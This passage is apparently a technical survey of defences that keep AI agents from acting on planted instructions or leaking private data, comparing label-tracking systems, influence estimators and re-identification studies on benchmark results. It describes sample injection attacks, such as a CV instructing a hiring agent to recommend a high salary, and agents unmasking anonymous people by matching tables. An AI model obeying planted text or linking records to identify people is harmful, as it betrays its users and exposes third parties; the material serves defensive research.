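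4. It tries to email the summary to Eve. GAAP looks up whether Ana has allowed the contents of the note to go to Eve, and asks her if it finds no earlier answer.

Step 3 needs permission too, because GAAP treats the company that runs the model as an outside party.

GAAP also tracks information that leaks through a choice of action. In the earlier example, the choice between the York and Leeds channels gave away a departure. In a GAAP program, that choice would be a visible "if" instruction. The interpreter finds the nearest later instruction that every path from the "if" must reach, and gives everything between the "if" and that point the label of the data used in the comparison. The post in the York channel would therefore carry the note's label even though the notice is harmless. When GAAP blocks a call, the program continues and receives an error message with the same label, so an outsider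 can't learn the secret by watching for a refusal.

GAAP loses this precision when a program returns results to the planner. If the user permits this, the planner reads the results and writes a new program, and GAAP puts the results' labels on every call in that program. Label creep then recurs, but only for data that the planner chose to read.

The designs differ in who calls the isolated model and in what their labels record:

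| Design | Where summarising takes place | Label on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Willison's pattern | In an isolated model | No formal label; the planner receives only a variable name |
| FIDES | In an isolated model, or in the planner if it inspects the text | Join of the context label and the labels of the texts used |
| CaMeL | In an isolated model called by the program | Restrictions on every value passed to that model |
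| GAAP | In an isolated model called by the program | Names of all the private items passed to that model |

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025, mainly with GPT-4o, against instructions planted by an attacker who knows the agent's tools. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, after manual correction of the benchmark's scoring. With checks, none succeeded against either.

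Hiding alone thus stopped most of the attacks. The other 21 succeeded because nothing prevented the planner from inspecting a variable and then continuing with the attacker's text in its context. Even without checks, no attacks succeeded against the simpler planner, which couldn't inspect variables.

The corrected counts leave out attacks that only change the agent's wording. For instance, one planted instruction tells the agent to recommend a particular destination as gorgeous. FIDES doesn't prevent this, but the recommendation keeps its untrusted label, so an application could warn the user.

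The checks affected ordinary work very unevenly. The table shows the percentage of user tasks each planner completed with GPT-4o when not under attack.

| Environment | Basic, no checks | Basic, with checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

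Averaged over the four environments, the checks cut the basic planner's completion rate from 84% to 42% and FIDES's from 61% to 50%. FIDES is therefore the better planner when a company enforces the policies. Moving from an unprotected basic planner to FIDES with checks would still lower the completion rate by 34 percentage points.

The order is reversed on travel tasks, where the basic planner with checks completes more tasks than FIDES. Many of these tasks use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context as long as no private data reaches an unauthorised reader, which never happens in these tasks. The checks therefore don't reduce the basic planner's completion rate on them, while FIDES still has to work through variables, which GPT-4o often handled badly. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, the basic planner completed 75% of travel tasks with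 checks and FIDES completed 68%. This 7-point gap, down from 32 points with GPT-4o, supports the explanation.

The paper's headline figure for the loss from hiding data is only 6.3%, but it doesn't name the model beside that figure. The figure comes from o1 with the policy checks switched off, where the basic planner averaged 84% and FIDES just under 78%. The GPT-4o results, also with checks off, imply a loss of about 24 points. With checks on, FIDES with o1 averaged 61%, which is 23 points below the unprotected planner. The 6.3% therefore measures how much the variables hindered a strong model, and leaves out the effect of the calls that the policy refused.

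Many of those refusals were correct under the policy. When a user asks the agent to follow payment instructions in an untrusted file, the planner has to read the file, and the policy then blocks the payment. Other failures were planner mistakes, such as confusing variable names.

Completion rates also include some lucky guesses. With GPT-4o and no checks, the simpler planner finished 43% of the travel tasks even though it couldn't read any reviews or ratings, and Costa and colleagues found that it sometimes guessed the right hotel. With o1 it finished 2%. Some of FIDES's successes with GPT-4o may be guesses too, so I would not give much weight to a difference of a few points.

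For Ana's purposes, a larger gap in the evidence is that the results measure the effect of hiding untrusted text but not confidential text. The design hides any field whose label would raise the context label, but the tests created variables only for untrusted data and left confidentiality to the policy checks. Ana's staff note is trusted, so with that setup it would have gone straight into the planner's conversation and limited the context's readers to Ana and Ben.

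### Human approvals and newer models

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair to protected agents because they require those agents to finish each task without help but leave out the approvals an unprotected agent would need in practice. Coding assistants, for instance, commonly ask the user before running a command. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many tool calls in each successful task would need a person's approval. The basic agent needed approval for every consequential call, while FIDES needed it only for calls that failed a policy check.

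With OpenAI's o3-mini, the basic agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Over all the tasks they completed, the basic agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals and FIDES needed 18.8. These figures are based on the assumption that people approve every legitimate request and catch every attack. Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead people to approve without checking, which is a reason to want fewer prompts.

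The Prudentia agent runs on top of FIDES. It tells the planner which labels and policies apply, and makes the planner give a reason each time before it reads a variable. Prudentia can also ask the user to trust a whole document instead of requesting a series of separate approvals. On o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without human help. On o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

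Hiding text can also help an agent complete more tasks. On WASP, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks with planted instructions, Prudentia stopped every attack without asking for any approval. It also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model tested. On the Reddit tasks with o4-mini, it completed 63.9% and the basic agent 36.1%, because the planted text often confused the basic agent. These tasks suit the method unusually well because the agent only has to upvote a post or add a comment, which doesn't require reading what other users have written.

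CaMeL's record on newer models is worse. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL and FIDES cut the number of completed AgentDojo tasks by up to 30% in 2025. When Stanley and colleagues ran CaMeL in 2026, its completion rate dropped so much with GPT-5.6 Sol that they reported its results with the older GPT-5 instead. With GPT-5, it still completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than GAAP did with GPT-5.6 Sol. For AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and changing plans, they cite a 0% completion rate from the benchmark's paper and attribute it to CaMeL's inability to revise a plan.

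GAAP did much better with GPT-5.6 Sol. It roughly matched an unprotected agent on AgentDojo and scored 10% lower on AgentDyn. For these runs, however, Stanley and colleagues assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so permission checks could not make a task fail. The results therefore measure only how much planning in GAAP's language lowers the score.

About 4% of tasks failed because of that structure. In one, the program told an isolated model to find the most recent email about resetting a password. The model picked one from a suspicious address, and the program used it without checking it. In another, the planner had left an instruction never to attempt a purchase twice, so the agent gave up when the shop told the user to enter a one-time code and try again. In both cases, the planner had to write the instruction without knowing what situation it would apply to.

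GAAP is also slower and more expensive than the unprotected agent. An average task took 188 seconds instead of 28, and running both benchmarks cost about $81 instead of $28. Much of the extra cost comes from writing branches that the program never runs.

### Tests with private data

Stanley and colleagues tested confidentiality separately, on 20 tasks and seven attacks. All seven attacks succeeded on at least some tasks against the unprotected agent. Five worked when a second language model judged every tool call, and five worked against Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes a policy for the task from trusted information. None worked against GAAP. One of the attacks told the agent to call different tools depending on whether a private record said the user had diabetes. GAAP's labels on branches are meant to stop this kind of leak, which a filter that reads only the contents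 of each call would miss because the choice of tool reveals the diagnosis.

GAAP's guarantee has limits that matter to someone like Ana. It protects confidentiality but not integrity, so a planted instruction can still make the agent do something unwanted as long as no private data leaves without permission. It also doesn't protect private data that the user types into the request, so Stanley and colleagues advise writing "given my age" and letting the program look up the number.

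GAAP also relies on the user to answer permission questions sensibly. If Ana approves the disclosure to Eve without thinking, GAAP will send the email. In the attack tests, Stanley and colleagues supplied most of the answers from permissions they had set in advance. Over a run of 100 tasks, GAAP asked 1.5 questions per task when it remembered earlier answers and 3.8 when it didn't. One task produced 57 questions without this memory and 7 with it.

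FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, lets the agent read private records and summarise them in its own context. It registers each summary as a derived record, which needs authorisation for every source behind it. Before the agent sends anything to a recipient whom the data's owner has not approved, an isolated model compares the proposed text with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". The proof of confidentiality explicitly excludes cases where this model wrongly returns "safe".

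The tests ran agents on DeepSeek-V3.2 against attackers who make ordinary-looking requests, and did not cover prompt injection. In one attack, the attacker fills a shared page with true and false statements about someone's health and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing sensitive, but it leaves only the true statements on the page. This attack exposed 75.6% of the sensitive items when the defence relied on detailed instructions in the prompt, and 2.3% with FlowSeal. For another attack, which invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, exposure fell from 52.2% to 0.5%. Agents using FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% completed with the best prompt-based defence.

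The comparison did not include FIDES. One reason the paper gives is that FIDES was built for a different purpose. The paper also claims that FIDES enforces its policies through the language model. This contradicts Costa and colleagues, who describe ordinary code checking the labels before each call.

A further test replaced the isolated model's verdict with an automatic refusal, so the label on restricted data was never lifted. Every recipient was unapproved, and the data's owners ignored all requests for permission. Under these conditions, FlowSeal leaked 1.3% of items in the shared-document attack but completed none of the harmless tasks. With automatic approval instead, the agent completed 79.4% of harmless tasks and leaked 24.9% of items. FlowSeal's balance between preventing leaks and completing tasks therefore depends on the isolated model's judgement, whereas FIDES and GAAP can enforce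 their labels without using a model to decide whether a text is safe.

FlowSeal also often withheld data it should have shared. In a separate test of legitimate requests, the data owners had instructions to consent if asked. With FlowSeal, the agent disclosed the requested records in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% with the prompt-based defences, mostly because it asked for consent less often.

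## Estimating which inputs shaped an output

Hiding restricted text from the planner limits label creep, but the planner may need that information. Another remedy is to let the model read everything and label each output based only on the inputs that influenced it. Costa and colleagues say their framework can accommodate such labels, though they left them out for simplicity.

An estimate of influence can miss a dependency, and this can leak data unless the system regenerates the output from the inputs it kept. Suppose a system wrongly estimates that the staff note had no influence on Ana's briefing for Eve. Eve receives the secret if the system only removes the note's label from the finished text, but if the model writes the briefing again without the note, she receives a shorter version that reveals nothing about the staff.

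### Answering again from a smaller context

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for a less restricted set of inputs that would have led to much the same answer. Their system works in four steps:

1. The model answers from the full context C, which gives a draft y.
2. The system picks a less restrictive label L′ and forms a smaller context C′ from the documents whose labels are at or below L′.
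3. It measures how well C′ accounts for the draft. If C′ does nearly as well as C, the system accepts L′ and tries labels that are less restrictive still.
4. The model writes a new answer from the smaller context. The system releases this answer with the label L′ and discards the draft.

Step 3 uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the draft has n tokens (the word pieces a model works with) and the model gives the i-th token probability pᵢ, then

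PP = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A draft whose tokens each have probability one half has a perplexity of 2. The system accepts the smaller context if

PP(y | C′) − PP(y | C) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance chosen in advance.

In Ana's parking task, "Do you need a parking space on Tuesday?" follows from her request alone. Removing the staff note barely changes the question's perplexity, so the model writes the question again without the note, and the new text may go to anyone. In the briefing, removing the note greatly increases the perplexity of "Its team will be one smaller from the spring", so the search should keep the note and its label. If the search wrongly dropped the note, the new briefing would describe the customer support work but leave out the departure.

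As Siddiqui and colleagues point out, this protection holds even when a planted instruction misleads the search, because ordinary code decides which documents the second run receives. The protection covers the words of the new answer but not the decision to accept the smaller context, which the system makes after reading everything. If the system sends Eve the parking question only when the staff note doesn't mention her parking, she can infer from the question that the note doesn't mention it. This leaks about one bit, as do the refusals Denning described.

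The experiments used Llama 2 models from 2023. In one test, each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, so there were 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations to search. The search found exactly the right combination for 86% of questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for only 2% of questions with the smaller model and 13% with the larger one.

A test with news articles shows why the second run matters. It had 3,465 questions about pairs of reliable and unreliable articles, and a better label was possible for 647 of them. With the smaller model, the search improved 57% of these labels when it always had the relevant articles. But 23% of all the labels it lowered were mistakes, because the correct answer needed the unreliable article. In those cases the second run produces a poorer answer, whereas a system that kept the draft would have marked unreliable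 content as trusted.

The evidence for agents is more limited. Siddiqui and colleagues report getting a better label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases, but their dataset has 40 hand-written conversations, and a better label was possible in only 20 of them.

### Masking text before each step

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates influence before the model writes, at every step of an agent's run. A component called a screener reads the whole conversation and marks the parts that the next step needs. The system joins the labels of those parts into one label ℓ and blanks out everything not labelled at or below ℓ. The agent's model then chooses a tool call based on what is left. If the tool's policy doesn't allow ℓ, the system asks the user. The system labels the result with the join of ℓ and the tool's own label.

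Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first uses another language model to identify which numbered parts of the conversation are relevant. In the second, the agent writes a draft message, and a small open model then measures attention, the weight a language model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. A trained classifier uses these weights to label each part of the conversation as relevant or not.

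A screener's mistake makes the agent somewhat less useful but doesn't release masked text. If the screener wrongly marks the staff note as irrelevant, the model writes to Eve without seeing the note. If it wrongly marks the note as relevant, ℓ becomes more restrictive and Ana gets an unnecessary question. Likewise, if an attacker tries to fool the screener, either the attacker's text gets masked or its untrusted label reaches the policy check. The decision about what to mask can still reveal a little information, as it can in Siddiqui and colleagues' system.

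On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke the policy. One attack in the workspace environment was not counted because the planted text was in a field labelled as the user's own. Zhong and colleagues had assigned labels by type of source, such as external web pages and transaction notes, without looking at where the benchmark's attacks were planted. This way of labelling is closer to what a company could do than the one used to test FIDES.

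Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. Under attack, it fell by less than 1% and about 3% respectively, presumably in part because the attacks also keep an unprotected agent from completing some tasks. In these tests, the system skipped every suspicious call instead of asking anyone. On Slack tasks, which often involve reading an outside website and acting on it, completion fell to 22% with the language-model screener and 33% with the attention screener. The attention screener's classifier was trained on 40 AgentDojo cases, so its results on that benchmark may overstate its performance.

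A second test, closer to Ana's problem, has 37 tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking where the conversation contains private data such as a card number. A system that asks the user before every call asked needlessly in 11 tasks. The language-model screener cut this to three and the attention screener to six. Each screener also failed to ask in four tasks where the agent needed private data. The system had masked the data, so it didn't leak, but the agent went ahead without information it needed, such as the card number. (The paper's printed definitions of the two error rates are swapped, but its discussion makes the meaning clear.)

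Identifying exactly which kinds of private data a call used was harder. The language-model screener got the full list right 70% of the time and the attention screener 57%. A baseline that listed every private item in the conversation was right 56.7% of the time, so the attention screener was hardly better on this measure than no estimation.

RTBAS roughly doubles the money and time a task takes. With the language-model screener, a banking task cost 3.2 cents instead of 1.5 and took 9.7 seconds instead of 4.4. Zhong and colleagues say that Siddiqui and colleagues' search needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for four to six levels of label, and argue that RTBAS's overhead is small by comparison. That range assumes labels can combine in any way. With a simple scale such as public, internal and secret, the search checks one level at a time and stops at the first failure.

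### Links added to finished text

*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) links each sentence of an agent's output to the input text that seems to support it. The program runs beside the agent and never has the model regenerate its output. It needs no access to the model's internals because it compares only texts.

The comparison uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or sentence. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For an output sentence s, the program first searches each input document for the stretch of words w with the highest score

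score(w) = (mean over words t in s of the best match for t in w) × √(length of w).

The program then compares the whole sentence with the best stretch from each document and chooses the document whose stretch is most similar. The sentence inherits that document's record of origin, with its confidence multiplied by the similarity. The program attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge.

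This is a problem for confidentiality labels. If "Its team will be one smaller from the spring" had a similarity of 0.4 to the staff note, the record would give the note a 40% share and the model's general knowledge 60%, although that general knowledge could not have included the departure. The more freely a model rewords a secret, the less of it the record traces to the source. Choosing one document per sentence is also a problem, because a sentence that merges the note with the web page may inherit only the page's record.

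The program identified the right type of source (the user's request, the web or the model's knowledge) for 66% to 79% of sentences in answers from three models, and for 55% to 63% in sessions of up to 40 turns. The labelled material consists of only 71 Chinese sentences from ten cases. Hou and colleagues aim to trace mistakes and trim stale documents from a conversation, and they put security outside the scope of the work. Links that are right two times out of three can help someone investigate an incident, but they are a poor basis for removing a restriction.

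### Signals from inside the model

Estimates can also come from the model's own computation. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, ask how far the model's next word would shift if a passage in its input changed very slightly. They change the passage's embeddings by small random amounts and treat the model as a noisy channel that carries those changes to the output. For such a channel, the information transmitted is

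I = ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ).

The I inside the brackets is the identity matrix, A describes how strongly the output responds to each direction of change, and τ sets the size of the changes. If the output doesn't respond to any change, A and the information are both zero.

Štorek and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent that reads a CV in which the applicant has planted an instruction to recommend them at a salary of $200,000. The agent follows the instruction. The planted text scores 82 bits, the company's hiring criteria 27 and the remaining text 16, so the recommendation depended mainly on the applicant's instruction. They report near-perfect recall on three agent benchmarks, meaning the method found almost all the flows it should have found.

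Their proof concerns small changes around one prompt, and a decision can depend heavily on a document without responding to small changes in it. The agent in the earlier example posts a notice in York if somebody is leaving Leeds, and in Leeds otherwise. For a choice between two words, the response to small changes is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen word. At p = 0.5 this is 0.25, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01. An agent that is almost certain to choose York therefore appears to depend very little on the note, although a different note would have sent the notice to Leeds. *Sightline* documents this failure and adds that confident outputs are common. In about a fifth of the outputs it examined from one open model, all the alternatives together had a probability below 1%.

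*Sightline* uses attention instead. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, a small change at one position can affect a later position only through attention, so an input with zero attention could not have had such an effect. But the model gives every input at least a little attention, and the paper proves that an input can decide the answer even when its attention signal is weak. An input can also receive strong attention without being used.

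For this reason, *Sightline* learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, and sets its threshold to allow a chosen miss rate. With that rate set to 1%, it missed about 1% of real dependencies and removed 44% to 66% of the false ones, depending on the model. It works on a finished call and doesn't regenerate anything, so a restriction it removes by mistake stays removed.

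### NeuroTaint, stage by stage

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to find data flows in the log of a finished run. It records which sources could have reached each sink, including those whose data passed through memory, and then looks for evidence that one of them did. It starts with literal evidence, which takes little compute to check, and moves to the next stage only if it finds none.

**Planted token.** When a source returns text, NeuroTaint adds a random string κ to it. The score is 1 if κ appears in the text at the sink and 0 otherwise. If Ana's agent copied the entire note, including κ, this stage would detect the copy, but a summary would probably leave κ out.

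**Longest common subsequence.** This is the longest series of items that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is

σ₂ = |LCS(source, sink)| / min(|source|, |sink|),

and NeuroTaint reports a flow at 0.15 or above. The paper doesn't specify whether the items are characters or words, so take words. The note, "Dan Holt's job in Leeds ends in March", has eight. The simple summary, "One post in Leeds goes in the spring", also has eight and shares "in", "Leeds" and "in" with it, which gives 3/8 = 0.375 and an alarm. The merged summary has 20 words and shares only "Leeds" with the note. Its score is 1/8 = 0.125, just under the threshold.

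**Embedding similarity.** The third stage compares the meaning of the two whole texts:

σ₃ = e(source) · e(sink) / (‖e(source)‖ ‖e(sink)‖),

where e gives a text's embedding. The usual threshold is 0.60, with 0.85 for text retrieved from memory or a document store. More than half of the merged summary concerns customer support, which pulls its embedding away from a note about one person's job. It could well fall below 0.60.

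**Comparison by chunks.** A long web page may contain one relevant paragraph, so this stage splits the source into groups of sentences cⱼ and takes the highest similarity:

σ₄ = maxⱼ cos(e(cⱼ), e(sink)).

This must also reach 0.60, and a separate measure of coverage must reach 0.10. Splitting into chunks adds nothing for Ana's note, because the note is a single sentence and its only chunk is the note itself. The unrelated material is in the email, and NeuroTaint doesn't split the text at the sink.

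**Counterfactual judgement.** If the first four stages find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the source with a neutral result such as "No relevant information found." It then asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call with the same arguments. Without the note, Ana's agent might still have emailed Eve about Leeds, but it would have had no reason to mention a smaller team, so the model should answer no. If it does, NeuroTaint reports a flow.

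This last stage can also detect control influence, where data affects the choice of action without appearing in it. In the York example, a judge who imagines the note removed should conclude that the agent would have posted in Leeds, so the York post depended on the note. If the note instead reports no departures, the agent posts in Leeds, as it would have with a neutral placeholder. The judge then finds no influence, even though readers of the post could infer that nobody is leaving. The stage is not a full test for non-interference because it compares the real source with only one alternative.

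Two sources that contain the same fact cause a related problem. NeuroTaint neutralises one source at a time, so if either of two private documents would have been enough to produce the output, neutralising one leaves the output unchanged and the judge may decide that neither influenced it. In *Sightline*'s tests on duplicated content, a method that removed one input at a time scored between 54 and 69 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. Siddiqui and colleagues' search largely avoids this problem because it removes every document above a given label at once, so any remaining copy is one the model was allowed to use.

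The judge also only predicts what the agent would have done. Its confidence is self-reported, and Cai and colleagues warn against reading it as a calibrated probability.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own benchmark of 200 scenarios with a flow and 200 without, across 20 software frameworks for building agents. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, which gives a precision (the share of alarms that were right) of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES.

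| Evidence needed to find the flow | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted token | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Overlapping strings | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| One part of a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Effect on the agent's action | 40 | 37 | 17 |

Detecting ten of the 13 misses would have required comparing meaning. In seven of them the agent had paraphrased the data repeatedly, and in two the data had passed through another session or another agent. A record of origin would be most useful in these cases, because a person reading the output would also struggle to recognise the source.

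The false alarms are even more concentrated. NeuroTaint flagged all 14 TaintBench scenarios in which the outgoing text shares a topic with a source but doesn't come from it, and only two of the other 186 harmless scenarios. An office agent handles sources on the same topic all the time. For example, Ana's private note and the public web page are both about Leeds, so an email written only from the page could resemble the note. If 100 of the 200 harmless scenarios had been same-topic cases and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, its precision would have dropped to about 65%.

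The set-up may also have helped the detector's precision. Cai and colleagues report using a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60 for "safe-control policies", a term they do not explain. If it refers to the benchmark's harmless control scenarios, the detector was less sensitive in the cases where any alarm would count as an error.

We can learn little about conservative labelling from the comparison with FIDES. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, well above the baseline's 0.522. The baseline raised no alarms on four frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), which account for 40 of its 92 misses. A planner that joins the labels of everything it reads can't miss a labelled source in its own context, so these misses must come from how the baseline recognised paths or connected to the frameworks.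 It also missed 25 of the 30 flows between sessions or agents, where labels are lost unless the system stores them.

NeuroTaint's advantage over the baseline nearly disappears on two benchmarks by other researchers. Both systems scored at least 0.99 on InjecAgent and 0.760 on a subset of ToolEmu. Cai and colleagues reply that these benchmarks label unsafe actions, not data flows. That is a fair point, but it leaves TaintBench as the only evidence of a large advantage.

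Recall on TaintBench also depends on the agent's behaviour. The main results come from agents running on GPT-4.1 mini. When Cai and colleagues switched the agent to Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547, while its precision stayed at 0.889. They attribute the fall to stronger models refusing suspicious steps before any data reaches the sink. The benchmark's labels describe what each scenario was designed to produce, so a flow that the model never carried out still counts as a miss. Neither recall figure therefore measures only how well NeuroTaint detects flows that occurred. A better test would first establish which flows happened in each run and score the detector on those.

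Cai and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 review the 203 alarms and decide which actions to block. It rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct ones. They had told the model that topical overlap was a likely reason for a false alarm and that it should treat the benchmark's test markers as dangerous, so a model reviewing alarms in an ordinary office might do worse.

The audit adds only about a quarter of a second per unit of execution. But it takes place after the run, so Eve has already read the briefing by the time NeuroTaint reports it.

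### How much a missed dependency matters

Estimation lifts restrictions that conservative labelling would keep, and occasionally lifts one that was needed. *Sightline*'s figures allow a rough calculation of both effects for single model calls in open-source programs. Out of every 100 inputs, 12 to 14 had no effect on the output. With a miss rate of 1%, the method would remove the labels of five to nine of these, along with about one label that was needed. That is a modest gain, although agents would probably benefit more because they accumulate documents they never use. In *Sightline*'s test on an agent, the method removed about half of the unneeded labels.

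Misses also add up over repeated rewrites. If an agent rewrites a text 20 times, works only from the latest version each time, and has an independent 1% chance of losing the label at each step, the label has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of surviving. The methods that regenerate text avoid this because they never give a text a weaker label than the inputs the model received. However, they need extra model calls, and their answers sometimes lack something the user wanted.

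An attacker makes the estimates even less dependable. *Sightline*'s miss rate holds on average when new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold, but text written to defeat the estimator may not resemble them. Cai and colleagues exclude disguised characters and doctored images from the attacks they consider, and Hou and colleagues leave resistance to attack for later work. The AgentDojo attacks that Zhong and colleagues used try to hijack the agent, so they don't measure how easily someone could deliberately fool a screener. Fooling RTBAS's screener would mostly cause lost work, since masked text stays masked. Fooling NeuroTaint or LMLineage could make the record itself wrong, and no published miss rate for either covers an attacker who knows how the comparison works.

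## When merged data are more or less sensitive than their parts

A tracker could identify exactly which inputs shaped an output and still compute the wrong label, because the join only combines the restrictions already on those inputs. Two public items always have a public join (ℓ ⊔ ℓ = ℓ), even if together they reveal a patient's name and diagnosis. A hundred private receipts have a private join, even if only their total leaves the system. Both cases need a rule about the combination itself.

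### Harmless facts that identify a person together

Most US states collect hospital records, and by 2000 many had given copies without patients' names to researchers and companies. Sweeney (2000) pointed out in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* that these records often still included each patient's date of birth, sex and postcode. For $20 she bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three items with each voter's name and address. Anyone who matched the two files could link names to diagnoses. Two sexes, five postcodes and a century of birth dates allow 365,000 combinations, and the city had only 54,805 voters.

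Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that these three items were likely to single out 87% of the US population. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found 61% for the same census and 63% for the 2000 census. He couldn't fully explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected that it came partly from the 1990 postcode data, which grouped ages into five-year bands.

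Golle's calculation shows what the risk depends on. Suppose n people share a postcode, a sex and a year of birth, and births are spread evenly over the year. The chance that nobody else in the group has a given person's birthday is

(364/365)^(n−1).

For n = 200, about the median for Americans under 50, this is 58%. Without the day and month, the three items single out only 0.2% of the population. The sensitivity of the combined record therefore depends on how many similar people live nearby, which neither file's label records.

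Matching records this way used to take a specialist. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can do it, and whether they do it without being asked. Each case in their benchmark, InferLink, has two invented ten-person tables. One table is anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns, two of which contain rare values that narrow the match, such as an unusual number of refunds.

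In one case, the agent gets a purchase history and an anonymous log of product reviews, and the user asks whether customers who write reviews spend more. Using the same tables, a second request asks for any customer who appears in both, and a third names a customer to find in the anonymous log. Each of the three requests is tested on 20 pairs of tables for each of three kinds of clue, for a total of 180 cases. The results table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent identified the right person, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a privacy instruction added.

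| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 40, then 5 | 13, then 0 | 77, then 7 |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48, then 7 | 85, then 0 | 92, then 7 |
| Find a named person | 72, then 20 | 85, then 2 | 98, then 3 |

Claude 4.5 identified the person in 46 of the 60 cases where the user only wanted an analysis. The design probably raises that number, because Ko and colleagues kept only tasks that need both tables, which gives an agent a reason to match rows. Each table also has only ten people, so there are few possible matches. The privacy instruction worked well but lowered scores on the harmless analysis by 5 to 10 points. On requests to find a named person, it cut Claude 4.5's task score from 99% to 45%. Ko and colleagues call this over-refusal, although refusing to unmask a named customer is arguably the right response.

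They also repeated a famous attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Given two of a user's ratings, with the stars and dates slightly altered, GPT-5 found the right user among 1,000 in 79% of cases. A hand-built matching method from 2008 scored 56%, or 60% when its date tolerance matched the size of the alterations. Claude 4.5 scored 53%, below the older method in both settings.

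A system can forbid a known combination. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where a doctor may read customer profiles and health records separately, but may link them only if a consent record exists. A lineage record helps because it shows that both sources went into a result. But someone has to think of the pair in advance. In another of Ko and colleagues' tests, an agent with web access read 40 anonymous search histories, chosen for their recurring personal details, and found other sources online to match them with. The researchers could confirm the identities of ten people. Nobody could have listed in advance all the public pages that made those matches possible.

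### Private rows that add up to a public total

Summers and Wu's main example is an agent that prepares tax returns from a table of many users' receipts. One of their rules, called Private, allows a result built from receipts to leave only if it combines receipts from more than one user. Suppose the table has three rows:

| Row | User | Category | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | Ana | Travel | 120 |
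| r₂ | Ben | Travel | 80 |
| r₃ | Ana | Meal | 40 |

The agent asks for total spending by category. If each receipt's label lists its owner as the only reader, the travel total's label is {Ana} ∩ {Ben} = ∅, so nobody may read it. Under the Private rule, the travel total of 200 may leave because it draws on two users' receipts, but the meal total of 40 may not because it draws on only one user's.

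Write R(o) for the set of receipts that contributed to an output row o. The rule is

|{user(r) : r ∈ R(o)}| > 1.

Looking at the totals wouldn't help, since 40 looks no more private than 200. Summers and Wu's software, Passant, applies the rule by changing the query before the database runs it:

1. Passant checks that the query reads the receipts table, so the rule applies.
2. It adds an instruction to count the different users behind each total.
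3. The database computes the totals and the counts together, and drops any total with a count of one.
4. The database removes the column of counts and returns the remaining totals.

*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that recording every contributing row can slow a query more than 10,000-fold, so Passant never stores R(o). On a standard set of database queries, Passant added less than 10% to the running time of all but one query. Those timings used a rule about the largest quantity in each group, which Passant can check by updating a single number. For the receipts rule, Passant has to keep track of which users it has already counted, so that rule may add more running time.

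A language model is a poor substitute for this check when it can't see the contributing rows. DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory behind the work, gave two models a tax rule on meals and ten queries with their results, and asked whether each query broke the rule. Five did. The best accuracy was 50%, which GPT-5.5 reached by rejecting every query. The rule depends on a category stored with the receipt, not with the expense. Models can check some kinds of rules, since in another of Summers and Wu's tests GPT-5.2 correctly judged 1,000 status changes against a short list of permitted ones.

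Requiring a total to include more than one user's data is weak protection. If Ana sees the travel total of 200, she can subtract her own 120 and learn that Ben spent 80. A minimum of three users, which Summers and Wu cite as the US federal standard for public reports, prevents this unless two of the three compare figures.

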